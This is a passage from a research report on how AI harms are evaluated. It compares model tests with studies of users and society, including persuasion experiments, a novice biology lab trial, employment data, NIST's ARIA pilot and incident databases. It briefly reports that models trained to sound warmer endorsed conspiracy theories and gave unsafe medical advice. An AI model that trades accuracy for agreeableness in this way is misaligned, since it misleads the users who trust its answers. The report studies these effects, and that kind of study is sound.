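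The other half could reflect stricter indicators, less disclosure or both. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years scored lower in 2025. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while the other four each lost fewer than ten. IBM and Writer improved despite the new rules, and IBM's 95 was the highest score in any edition. Stricter indicators alone would not explain why Mistral lost so much more than Amazon, which lost two points.

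The share of contacted companies that agreed to prepare a transparency report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The team collected the information itself for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, which had both submitted reports the year before. Companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher, perhaps because they can supply facts they had not published elsewhere. Companies' reluctance to take part may therefore explain some of the decline in scores.

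At least one company has clearly stopped disclosing information of the kind that Reuel and colleagues examine. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions involved in training its model in 2024, but disclosed none of these in 2025, when it still had one of the three highest scores. This is consistent with the decline in environmental reporting at launch. The two projects share a researcher, Kevin Klyman, but use different scoring systems.

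The index also provides a weak test of whether regulation encourages reporting. Companies that signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher than those that didn't, mainly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. More open companies may have been more willing to sign, so the difference doesn't show that the code changed anything. No newer edition of the index appears to have come out by October 2026. *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), published that month in the Brazilian magazine Exame, still reported the 2025 results, with a warning about the change in criteria.

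### A system card sorted by layer

Neither project sorts the contents of a release report by layer. A system card from the second half of 2026 shows how such a count might work and where it would be difficult. Anthropic published the card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model. Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses several of the card's evaluations.

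Anthropic doesn't label its evaluations by layer. The labels in the table are this report's own and are meant as an illustration. They apply the repository audits' definitions to four of the card's subjects. No second person has checked the labels.

| Subject in the card | What the evaluation concerns | Layer (own coding) |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity to publish harmful content to public package registries | Whether the model tends to upload harmful material to sites where programmers share code | Capability |
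| Biological threats: exercise with expert teams | What specialists can accomplish with the model's help | Human interaction |
| Autonomy threat model 2 | Whether using the model inside Anthropic speeds up AI research | Systemic impact |
| Model welfare | The interests of the model itself | None |

The first label is straightforward because the evaluation concerns the model's own behaviour. The biology exercise is harder to classify. Teams of experts used the model on research tasks, including one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and graders scored their reports. If the purpose is only to see how good a report the model can help produce, the exercise could count as a capability test with human operators. Red teaming by outside experts was hard to classify in the repository for the same reason.

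The human interaction label fits better because Anthropic also examined what the model made possible for the participants. Of the 16 people who worked on the bacteriophage task, 13 said they could not have completed it in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These figures are the judgments of participants and graders, so a comparison with similar teams without access to the model would be stronger evidence of its effect.

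The third label is the most debatable, because testing whether a model can do AI research belongs to the capability layer, while measuring whether employees' use of the model speeds up a whole company's research is a question about an institution. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold for this threat. Mowshowitz disagrees, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate was for a different internal model, which he considers reasonably close in ability.

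The three layers classify evaluations of harm that an AI system does to others, so model welfare assessments do not fit any of them. A coder who had to choose a layer would probably pick capability, because these assessments examine the model. This would raise the share of capability evaluations without adding any tests of safety as the audits define it.

The opening evaluation sections of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) include disallowed content, vision, accidental destruction of data, user confirmations during computer use, and jailbreaks. All appear to belong to the capability layer. Even the heading about user confirmations probably refers to whether the model asks before it acts, which an evaluator can test without any users. These subjects are too few to give shares for the whole card, and a count by heading would also depend on how a company arranges its material.

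The timing of system cards favours tests that can be run before release. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, Anthropic calls the contents "pre-deployment evaluations". A company can recruit experts or volunteers before release, but it can't yet observe how the public uses the finished model. If it studies that later, the results usually appear in a separate publication, which a count of system cards would miss.

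The Mythos 5.2 example also shows that readers can learn little from a layer label about the harm involved. One of the two upper-layer evaluations concerns specialists working on biology, and the other concerns the pace of research at an AI company. Neither provides evidence of whether ordinary users believe false answers or become dependent on the model, or of what happens to workers in other industries. None of the four subjects would probably earn a point on Reuel and colleagues' seven dimensions.

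## Studies of users and society published since the audits

Since the second repository audit closed in December 2023, researchers have run persuasion experiments with thousands of people, had novices work in a biology laboratory, and tracked the employment of young workers. The number of studies of users and society has clearly grown, but their share of all safety evaluations may not have, because tests of the model have multiplied too.

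### Growth in number and growth in share

Suppose 171 of 200 evaluations test the model and 29 test users or society. The upper layers then have 14.5% of the total, close to their share in the first audit. If tests of the model double to 342 and tests of users or society triple to 87, the upper layers' share rises to 20.3% of the new total of 429, and about four in five evaluations still test the model alone.

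The share of evaluations that test effects on people and society can also fall while the number of such evaluations rises. If tests of the model triple to 513 and tests of these effects double to 58, the share drops to 10.2%. If tests of the model only double, tests of these effects would have to grow almost twelvefold to match them in number.

These growth rates are invented because there is no newer count. But tests of the model appear to accumulate quickly. Röttger and colleagues found 59 open text datasets from 2024 alone, whereas the repository had 42 entries at the upper layers for the whole period up to December 2023. A large rise in the upper layers' share therefore seems unlikely. The content of the new studies is a better guide to progress, especially findings that a test of the model would have missed.

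### Persuasion experiments

The co-writing experiment in the repository tested whether a model that favours one side could shift people's opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can shift opinions further than skilled humans can. In four experiments, 6,923 participants held 18,978 text conversations with AI models or human persuaders.

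In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted about it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI model about a neutral topic. The models moved opinions 8.2 percentage points further than ordinary online workers did and 5.6 points further than the best performers from a persuasion tournament. They also moved opinions 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did and 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, four of whom were world champions.

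The debaters voted on which policy positions to argue, received paid time for research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but their results did not improve significantly.

Holding the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace made much more difference. Without restrictions, the models wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. With the restrictions, the AI did no better than the coached debaters.

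Testing the models alone could have shown that the restriction cut the factual claims in their messages from about 37 per conversation to 12, but finding out how people respond to those claims required participants. Conditions with more claims per conversation changed opinions more, and the total number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate ones. Participants also seldom noticed falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

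In September 2026, the team contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 who re-rated their opinions five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI model or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus and the fundraisers by 6.6%. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

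A single conversation with a persuasive model therefore seems to have little effect after several months, at least on the topics studied. However, the team had not planned the follow-up in advance and did not test whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect. Participants had also signed up for paid studies and talked with the model for a quarter of an hour, whereas a political campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the number of people a campaign reaches may matter more than how persuasive each exchange is, so their results can't be used to estimate the effect on an election.

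### A laboratory trial with novices

Developers often test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon by asking it questions about biology. By 2025, leading models were beating experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, experiment planning and troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this ability helps beginners in a real laboratory.

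They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI models and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' safety classifiers, which screen for hazardous content, were off. Participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence, and had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves.

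The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. Anyone who had seen only the benchmark scores would probably have expected the AI group to do much better.

The conversation records suggest some reasons. The models gave participants useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials for another task. Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, those with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced it would have helped.

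AI may still have helped participants in the trial. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, including 68.8% against 55.3% for growing cells, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger proportion of the AI group reached that step. The researchers also pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the fact because so few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

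*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* by Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) provides a way to interpret such a result. They define harmful capability uplift as a ratio:

*uplift = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI*

A ratio of 1 means AI makes no difference, and a ratio of 5 means people do five times as well with it. If nobody can do the task without AI but some people can with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that AI has given people a new ability.

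On the laboratory trial's main measure, the ratio is 0.79, but the margin of error runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend recruiting enough people to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase. The trial makes an increase of that size unlikely. Whether a doubling would be tolerable is a separate judgement that depends partly on how many people might try.

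Most earlier evidence is weaker. Vaccaro and colleagues review uplift studies, including ones by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and criticise small samples, missing control groups and inconsistent methods. Hong and colleagues found few earlier studies of practical laboratory work, and those had at most ten participants or covered only short tasks.

The trial tested models from mid-2025, and no comparable trial of 2026 models appears to have been published. Human trials in general have this problem, because developers may release several models while researchers plan, run and analyse one trial. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using existing trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then estimating a new model's uplift from its scores. Researchers would run another trial only as a spot check or when the estimate was worrying. The proposal resembles Ibrahim and colleagues' idea of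 using experiments to find out which model behaviours are worth testing automatically. Estimating uplift this way would need many more trials than now exist, because one trial in which strong benchmark scores brought little practical gain gives almost no information about where a larger gain would begin.

### Records of how people use AI

Experiments can show how a model affects people under set conditions, but estimating how common a problem is requires records of actual use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) discuss several sets of such records in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research published before December 2025.

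OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and that 0.07% show signs of a mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania. With roughly 700 million weekly users, that is about a million people and half a million people. A test of the model could record how it answers someone in distress, but not how many such people write to it.

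The percentages depend heavily on how well OpenAI can recognise these signs. If its method wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, false alarms would account for two-thirds of the 0.15%. Any cases it missed would raise the true figure. Outsiders have little chance to check because they rarely have access to the conversations. Bengio and colleagues name this lack of access as one of the main obstacles to research on how AI affects people's autonomy.

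Usage records also can't establish what caused the distress. Lonely people may seek out chatbots, chatbots may make people lonelier, or both. According to Bengio and colleagues, people who already have mental health problems tend to use AI more, and there is no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular disorder. Some studies suggest that chatbots can reinforce delusions in people already vulnerable to them.

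Other records cover work and everyday tasks. A 2025 paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research breaks down ChatGPT use by activity. Microsoft has estimated, from anonymised data largely from Windows users, that more than half of working-age people in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates use AI tools, compared with under 10% in many poorer countries. Such figures help researchers decide whom to study, but they do not measure harm, because a person who uses a chatbot for every report may be learning faster or forgetting how to write.

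Records of use can also show when a model that tests well performs poorly in practice. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. The benchmark had apparently not covered enough of what people asked. This finding is still about the answers, and researchers would have to follow the patients to learn whether anyone acted on them.

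### Employment data

The repository's entries on the economy included forecasts such as McKinsey's, which estimated AI's effects before they could appear in statistics. Economists have since looked for those effects in employment data. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, for example, used American payroll records and found a relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI.

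Bengio and colleagues describe the same pattern in American data, where employment in exposed jobs fell for younger workers after the release of ChatGPT but held steady or rose for older ones. In a British study, firms with high exposure slowed their hiring, particularly for junior positions. Two national studies, from Denmark and the United States, found no relationship between AI and overall employment. These findings are compatible, because young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce and a decline among them could easily go unnoticed in the total.

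AI can affect freelancers differently depending on their occupation. One study found that four months after ChatGPT's release, the number of writing jobs on an online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Another study found a sharp drop in demand for freelancers with skills that AI can replace, such as translation, but a 24% increase in demand for machine-learning programmers.

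A benchmark could not have produced these findings. A test may show that a model can draft a report as well as a junior analyst, but an employer could respond by hiring fewer analysts, producing more reports with the same number, or giving the analysts other work. The outcome depends on how many more reports customers want. Bengio and colleagues therefore think benchmarks of work tasks can indicate which occupations AI will affect but may not reliably predict jobs or wages.

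The main weakness of the employment studies is that most lack data on which workers or firms use AI. They rely instead on exposure, an estimate of how far AI could perform or assist with the tasks in a job. Comparing younger and older people in the same occupation helps to rule out causes that affect the whole occupation, but not causes that mainly affect beginners. For example, firms that expect a downturn might stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone. The consistent pattern across several studies makes a real effect of AI plausible, but its size remains uncertain.

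### Public programmes that test beyond the model

Two government bodies have also studied what happens when people use AI. One is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and standards. Its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme tests an application at three levels, described in the *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024). Model testing checks the capabilities a developer claims, red teaming stress-tests the application, and field testing examines how people engage with it in regular use.

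*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The three tasks were deliberately harmless. One was to discuss a television series without revealing the plot, which stood in for protecting private or dangerous information. The others were to plan meals around a person's dietary needs and to plan a trip without inventing facts.

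The full report on the pilot, by NIST (2025), shows how model testing differs from field testing. Model testing of the meal planner used eight fixed prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs, covering matters such as a nut allergy and a $50 budget. In field testing, people planned a meal of their choice and talked to the application for as long as they liked. They then rated how much they trusted it and how likely they were to cook the meal.

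NIST combined the testers' answers with experts' labels of the conversations to produce risk scores from 0 (lowest risk) to 10 (highest). The report gives three examples. Each row concerns a different application and task, so only scores within the same row are comparable.

| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: trip planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
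| B: television series | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C: meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Field testing gave a higher risk score than model testing for two of the applications, but a much lower one for the meal planner. Testing with people therefore doesn't always reveal more problems, and a set of fixed prompts is sometimes a harsher test than ordinary use.

The field-testing scores also average expert and user ratings, which differed considerably. Experts who read the conversations put the risk of the trip planner at 3.06, while people who had used it put the risk at 1.67. For the television application, users rated the risk higher than experts did, at 5.00 against 3.58. Users may overlook errors that an expert notices, or care about faults that an expert considers minor, and a test without users would miss both.

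These are examples from a pilot, and the table of scores has no margins of error. NIST lists the treatment of uncertainty as one area it still wants to develop. The questionnaire also stops at what people intend to do, and nobody checked whether they cooked the meal or whether it made anyone ill.

ARIA's progress since the pilot is hard to judge. NIST's publication list includes an *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, dated September 2026, which explains the components of an ARIA evaluation, so work on the method has continued. But the programme's page for documents and software, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, covers only the pilot, and NIST appears to have published no results from a second round. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the results of a two-day red-teaming exercise under ARIA also remained unpublished,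 reportedly because of political pressure.

According to its evaluation plan, ARIA does not certify products. A NIST official quoted in GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* expects later versions to let agencies and industries adapt the scores to the risks they are willing to accept. The programme's design document lists workforce effects only as a possible later addition, if resources allow. ARIA therefore covers the human interaction layer but not yet the systemic impact layer.

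The UK AI Security Institute's main published contribution in this area is the persuasion experiments. Five of the eight people who wrote the paper work there, and the institute supported the research. The follow-up in September 2026 suggests that the work was still active that autumn. The institute has made the data and code public but withholds nearly all the conversations, because they often contain personal details and because someone could use them to train a more persuasive model. Other researchers can therefore check the statistics but can't read most of the conversations behind them.

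### What experts concluded in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contains the broadest recent assessment of this evidence. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. Bengio and colleagues conclude that an "evaluation gap" remains, meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

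Finding out which model tests predict real effects is a separate problem from the context gap, which is the shortage of evaluations that examine people and society. Researchers could publish hundreds of user studies without learning this, though a few well-chosen trials could show that a cheap test is a good substitute for studying people. The two problems are related because researchers must measure real effects before they can tell whether a test predicts them.

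In one of the report's examples, researchers trained models to sound warmer. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as supporting a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions, so a developer who relied on those benchmarks would have seen little difference.

The report describes more evidence on manipulation and companion chatbots than a year earlier, and mentions the first studies that follow users over time. But Bengio and colleagues still find little long-term research on heavy or emotionally complex use, and they call the development of measures of real-world impact "immature and fragmented". The laboratory trial and the new persuasion experiments were published after the report's cut-off date, but neither would obviously change this judgement.

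Some contributors to the report had also produced evidence that it assessed. Shalaleh Rismani, first author of the review of ethics measures, was one of the report's core writers, and Kobi Hackenburg was an informal reviewer. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute helped run the secretariat. This overlap is unsurprising with so many contributors, but it means the report is not a fully independent confirmation of their findings.

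### Which harms researchers have studied repeatedly

The table sorts several harms by how much research there is on people or society. It draws on the research that Bengio and colleagues and Hong and colleagues cite or report, and on the newer studies already discussed. A specialist in any one field could probably add to it.

| Amount of research | Harm | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated studies | Persuasion and manipulation | Experiments with between 108 and 76,977 participants |
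| Repeated studies | Fewer jobs for young workers | Employment and hiring data from the United States and Britain |
| Repeated studies | Emotional dependence and loneliness | Surveys, usage records and early long-term studies of chatbot users |
| Repeated studies | Automation bias, or trusting an automated answer too readily | Experiments on medical diagnosis and data labelling |
| One or two studies | Practical help for novices in hazardous biology | One large randomised trial |
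| One or two studies | Loss of professional skill | One clinical study of tumour detection |
| One or two studies | Failure to recognise AI-generated video | One experiment with warning labels |
| None found | Society-wide effects of weaker individual judgement | None |

Persuasion is by far the best-covered harm. Bengio and colleagues list seven experiments as a representative sample, with more than 116,000 participants in total. One appears to be the co-writing experiment already in the repository rather than a new study. Only three compare AI with human persuaders. The smallest, with 108 people, tested whether an AI could lead participants into mistakes on a realistic task with long documents, and the AI raised their error rate by 40 percentage points.

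Studies of companion chatbots have reached different conclusions. Some link heavy use with more loneliness and less contact with other people, while others find that chatbots reduce loneliness or have no measurable effect. The results may differ because the studies covered different products, users and amounts of use.

Where there are only one or two studies, it is easy to give a single result too much weight. Clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. This is worrying if it holds for other professions, but one clinical setting is not enough to show that it does. In the video experiment, warning labels raised the proportion of AI-generated videos that people recognised from 10.7% to 21.6%, so most still went unnoticed. The experiment did, however, study people watching video, a type of output for which the audits had found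 no evaluations of any kind.

The last row concerns what might happen if many people's judgement weakened at once, for example if the staff who oversee AI in hospitals or power stations could no longer spot its mistakes. Bengio and colleagues consider such effects speculative and say that researchers lack methods to detect them. For fraud and fake intimate images, by contrast, there are many documented cases but little systematic data on how common or severe the harm is.

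The evidence is thinnest on some of the harms that developers test models for most often. Nearly all the repository's entries on representation and toxicity tested the model alone, and none of the newer studies described here measures how stereotyped or offensive output affects the people who see it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* doesn't fill this gap because it leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered. Relevant studies may well exist in psychology, law or environmental science. It is also unclear whether AI keeps its advantage when people can hear each other, because Hackenburg and colleagues studied only text and left speech to later research.

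## What a count of evaluations can and cannot prove

The repository audits found few evaluations of effects on users and society, but this doesn't necessarily mean researchers neglect them. The searches may have missed relevant studies, the auditors may have put some in the wrong layer, and one long study may be worth many short tests. Even a perfect count wouldn't show how many evaluations each layer needs. Rauh and colleagues themselves write that the number of evaluations isn't enough to judge how well researchers have covered a harm area.

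To see how much two of these problems could matter, suppose an audit finds 200 evaluations, of which 171 test the model, 18 test its effects on users and 11 test its effects on society. These numbers are invented, but their proportions are close to those in the first audit.

| Scenario | Capability | Human interaction | Systemic impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 171 (85.5%) | 18 (9.0%) | 11 (5.5%) | 200 |
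| A wider search adds 40 studies of society | 171 (71.3%) | 18 (7.5%) | 51 (21.3%) | 240 |
| A second coder moves 10 entries from capability to human interaction | 161 (80.5%) | 28 (14.0%) | 11 (5.5%) | 200 |

### Studies that don't call themselves evaluations

Economists who study AI and employment rarely describe their work as safety evaluation. They may write about "automation" or "productivity" without naming a particular chatbot. Researchers who track trust in the news also use their own terms. An audit that uses search terms from machine-learning research could miss both groups. If a wider search found 40 of their studies, the systemic impact share would rise from 5.5% to 21.3%.

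The second audit's search was broader than that, however. Its terms included the word "impact" on its own, and Rauh and colleagues counted research on economic impact as evaluation, including a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues. Even with the 40 extra studies, 71% of the evaluations would still be at the capability layer. Tests of the model would lose their majority only if the audit had missed 143 studies of users and society and no tests of the model. In practice, a wider search would find more of both. If it found 100 more tests of the model along with the 40 studies, the systemic impact share would be 15%.

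The objection is probably stronger now than for the original audits, because the studies of payrolls and hiring came after the second audit closed. Anyone who repeated the audit in 2026 with the same search terms could miss much more.

A higher share of evaluations for the layer could also hide gaps within it. For example, forty studies of the labour market would not show whether synthetic content has reduced trust in the press.

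### Evaluations on the border between layers

Some of the audits' labels are debatable, such as those for the two entries on red teaming GPT-4. In the example, moving ten entries from capability to human interaction raises the human interaction share by more than half, from 9% to 14%, but lowers the capability share only from 85.5% to 80.5%. The audits' small percentages are therefore much less certain than the large one.

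The capability share would fall below half only if a second coder moved 72 of the 171 entries to the upper layers and none in the other direction. If two competent people disagreed that often, the definitions of the layers would be useless.

Random coding errors make the context gap look smaller than it is. When most entries belong to one layer, more can be miscoded out of it than into it. If coders put one entry in 20 on the wrong side of the line between the model and the upper layers, a true total of 179 tests of the model would be counted as about 171.

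Other research suggests how much disagreement to expect. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,331 reported incidents involving AI and children. They compared two people's labels for a random sample of 150 incidents using Krippendorff's alpha. On this measure, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.73 on the type of harm and 0.67 on the failure behind it. Researchers usually want more than 0.80 before they draw firm conclusions, so the team treats its findings about failures as provisional. The two coders disagreed most where the categories are contested, for example over whether a use was improper or malicious.

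The boundary between capability and human interaction may be about as hard to apply. If so, the audits' shares for the upper layers could easily be wrong by several percentage points, but tests of the model would still be far more common.

### A prompt set and a field study each count as one

A researcher might write a set of prompts in a week, while a field study can take a year, but each adds one to the count. In the example, there are 5.9 tests of the model for every study of users or society. If the average study of users or society takes about six times as much work as the average test of the model, researchers have put about equal effort into both.

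A ratio of that size is possible. The laboratory trial with novices took eight weeks of sessions, and it would probably fill only one row of an audit. But good tests of the model can take a lot of work too. According to *The Evals Gap* (2024), an essay by Apollo Research, which tests advanced models, a small team may need several months to develop one suite of high-quality tests. Running the tests is often a small part of the total cost, perhaps 10%. There appears to be no comparison of average costs across the layers, so the audits can't show that researchers have put less effort into studying people.

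However, the effort put into an evaluation doesn't show how much it covers. Even an expensive trial answers a narrow question about a few models and one group of people. A developer who wants to know whether anyone has a method for measuring a particular harm learns more from the number of separate evaluations than from the hours spent on them. Empty categories are especially informative because no weighting can change them. The audits found no evaluations of generated video, and counting a field study as fifty evaluations instead of one wouldn't change that.

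### How many evaluations each layer needs

Researchers could need many more tests of models than studies of people, so equal numbers would be a strange target. Developers have to test every new model, often several times during training, but a finding about how people respond to confident false answers may remain useful for years.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing lists and frameworks. Of the risks it classified by timing, 62% arise after deployment and 13% before it. The paper says the right balance depends on how frequent and severe the risks are, which its review did not establish. The right balance of evaluations across the three layers depends on this too, and a count of evaluations does not establish it either.

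There is a good case for concentrating evaluations on the model. Developers can test it before release, when they can still change it or decide not to release it. If they fix a flaw in the model, every product that uses the new version benefits. For the most severe harms, such as help with a biological weapon, it would be reckless to wait for evidence from real use.

Apollo Research thinks there are too few tests even at this layer. Companies' safety frameworks already tie release decisions to the results of capability tests, but Apollo Research describes existing tests as spot checks that cover a few of the ways a harm could occur. More capable models can do more things, so they need more tests and more complicated ones. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it develops such tests and asks for more funding for the organisations that do. Still, the argument is reasonable,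 and it means that this layer could be poorly covered even though it has more than four-fifths of all evaluations.

The system safety argument against concentrating on the model is that harm depends on the setting. Jiao and colleagues describe a 2025 incident at a high school near Baltimore, where an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun and armed police handcuffed the student. A more accurate detector would make such mistakes rarer, but Jiao and colleagues attribute the severity of the incident to the school's procedure, which did not require anyone to confirm the alert before armed officers responded. Although the detector was not a generative model, a chatbot that raises alarms could cause the same problem.

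In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) extend the argument to the software around a model. A finished product usually combines a language model with databases, filters, instructions and services from several companies. Neumann and Singh call the combined effect of these parts on one another a cascade.

In one example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and working late. Another company's software then classifies the situation as a mental health crisis, and the language model writes a response for someone in crisis. The employer receives a formal report, although the employee was only describing a stressful day.

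Testing the language model alone would not reveal this, because the model only responded to the information it received. Testing the whole chatbot might reveal the unnecessary report, but not which part caused it or which company should fix it, because each company usually sees and controls only its own part. Neumann and Singh therefore want auditors to test models and also trace how the parts interact.

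Their argument explains convincingly how failures can arise, but they don't measure how often cascades cause harm. The argument also counts against the view that more user studies would be enough, because a study that records how employees react to the chatbot without examining what happens inside it would also fail to find the cause.

Neither side's argument shows what percentage of evaluations should test each layer. A more useful standard would start from particular decisions and harms. If a company relies on a test to decide whether to release a model, somebody should check whether the result predicts what happens in use. If a serious harm can't be detected in a model's outputs, there should be at least one sound study of the people it affects. By this standard, the audits' evidence of a gap is strongest where they found no studies and weakest where they found a dozen, because a dozen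 good ones might be enough.

### What incident records add

Records of past harm provide a check on the audits that doesn't depend on what researchers chose to test. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, analysed 499 incidents from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Two members of the team recorded who was harmed in each incident, the kind of harm, and the failures that contributed to it. They then matched the failures to the three layers.

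Failures in how people used a system contributed to 301 incidents, failures in development and evaluation to 118, failures of design to 112, and failures in how a developer released a system to nine. Some incidents had more than one kind of failure. The team placed failures of use mostly at the human interaction layer, failures in development and evaluation mostly at the capability layer, and failures of design mostly at the systemic impact layer. Malicious use was the most common single failure, with 198 incidents.

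About 60% of the incidents thus involved failures of use, while the human interaction layer has only 11% of the evaluations in the repository. This gap supports the audits less strongly than it seems to, because the layer at which something fails is not always the layer at which a test would help. Many of the malicious incidents involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos of people. When someone uses an image generator to make a fake intimate picture of another person, the failure is in the use, but the most obvious test, whether the generator will produce the picture, belongs to the capability layer.

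Jiao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a case in Spain where students used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. They label the failure as malicious use but recommend controls on what such tools generate. User studies would probably help more with the 23 incidents of improper use that Li and colleagues found. These include lawyers citing court cases that a chatbot had invented. An experiment could show what makes people check an answer before they rely on it.

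The types of harm are easier to compare with the audits' neglected areas. The matches in the table are approximate because the two projects divided harms differently, and one incident could have up to two harms.

| Harm in the incidents | Times recorded | Closest harm area in the repository | Evaluations in that area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation or identity theft | 108 | Human autonomy and integrity, or malicious use | 20 and 14 |
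| Political manipulation or interference | 95 | Malicious use | 14 |
| Loss of copyright or of rights over one's likeness | 69 | Human autonomy and integrity | 20 |
| Spread of misconceptions or false beliefs | 68 | Misinformation | 50 |
| Toxic content | 48 | Representation and toxicity | 101 |
| Pollution or excessive energy use | 2 | Socioeconomic and environmental | 13 |
| Job loss | 1 | Socioeconomic and environmental | 13 |

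The largest broad category in the incidents is "autonomy", with 178 harms, all but one of which are impersonation or the loss of rights over a person's work or likeness. The audits also listed human autonomy among the neglected areas, but their label covers largely different things. None of the repository's 20 autonomy evaluations tests a dedicated image or audio generator, so the gap is more serious than their number suggests.

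The incidents also support the audits' concern about malicious use, but barely support their concern about socioeconomic and environmental harms, which appear only a few times among the incidents.

The support is clearest for output types. Text systems were involved in 219 of the incidents (44%), image systems in 93, video systems in 76 and audio systems in 49. The remaining 62 involved systems with several types of output. The 76 video incidents show that video systems were already harming people, although no evaluation in the repository covered video output. This holds even if journalists are more likely to report deepfakes than other incidents.

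Most of the incidents harmed people who weren't using the system, such as the subject of a deepfake or the public during an election. Li and colleagues conclude that tests of the model mainly address harms to users, and that protecting everyone else also requires evaluations at the human interaction layer and probably more. Velázquez and colleagues had earlier analyzed 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI and found that most harmed the person using the system. Li and colleagues think generative AI causes harm differently, which is plausible, but the earlier team used language models to label the incidents, so some of the difference could come from the labeling method.

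### What reaches an incident database

Incident databases depend mainly on the press, so they contain the kinds of harm that make news. Li and colleagues expect them to overrepresent sensational and easily understood events such as deepfake impersonations. Problems that companies find during development rarely become public, and some people have reason to hide their use of AI at work or university.

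Both databases the team used define an incident as a single event. A company that hires fewer junior staff every year, or a person who gradually loses the ability to write without help, may never produce an event that a journalist could report. The table's one case of job loss is therefore very weak evidence that AI rarely puts people out of work. Like tests of a model's outputs, the databases are poor at detecting slow harms.

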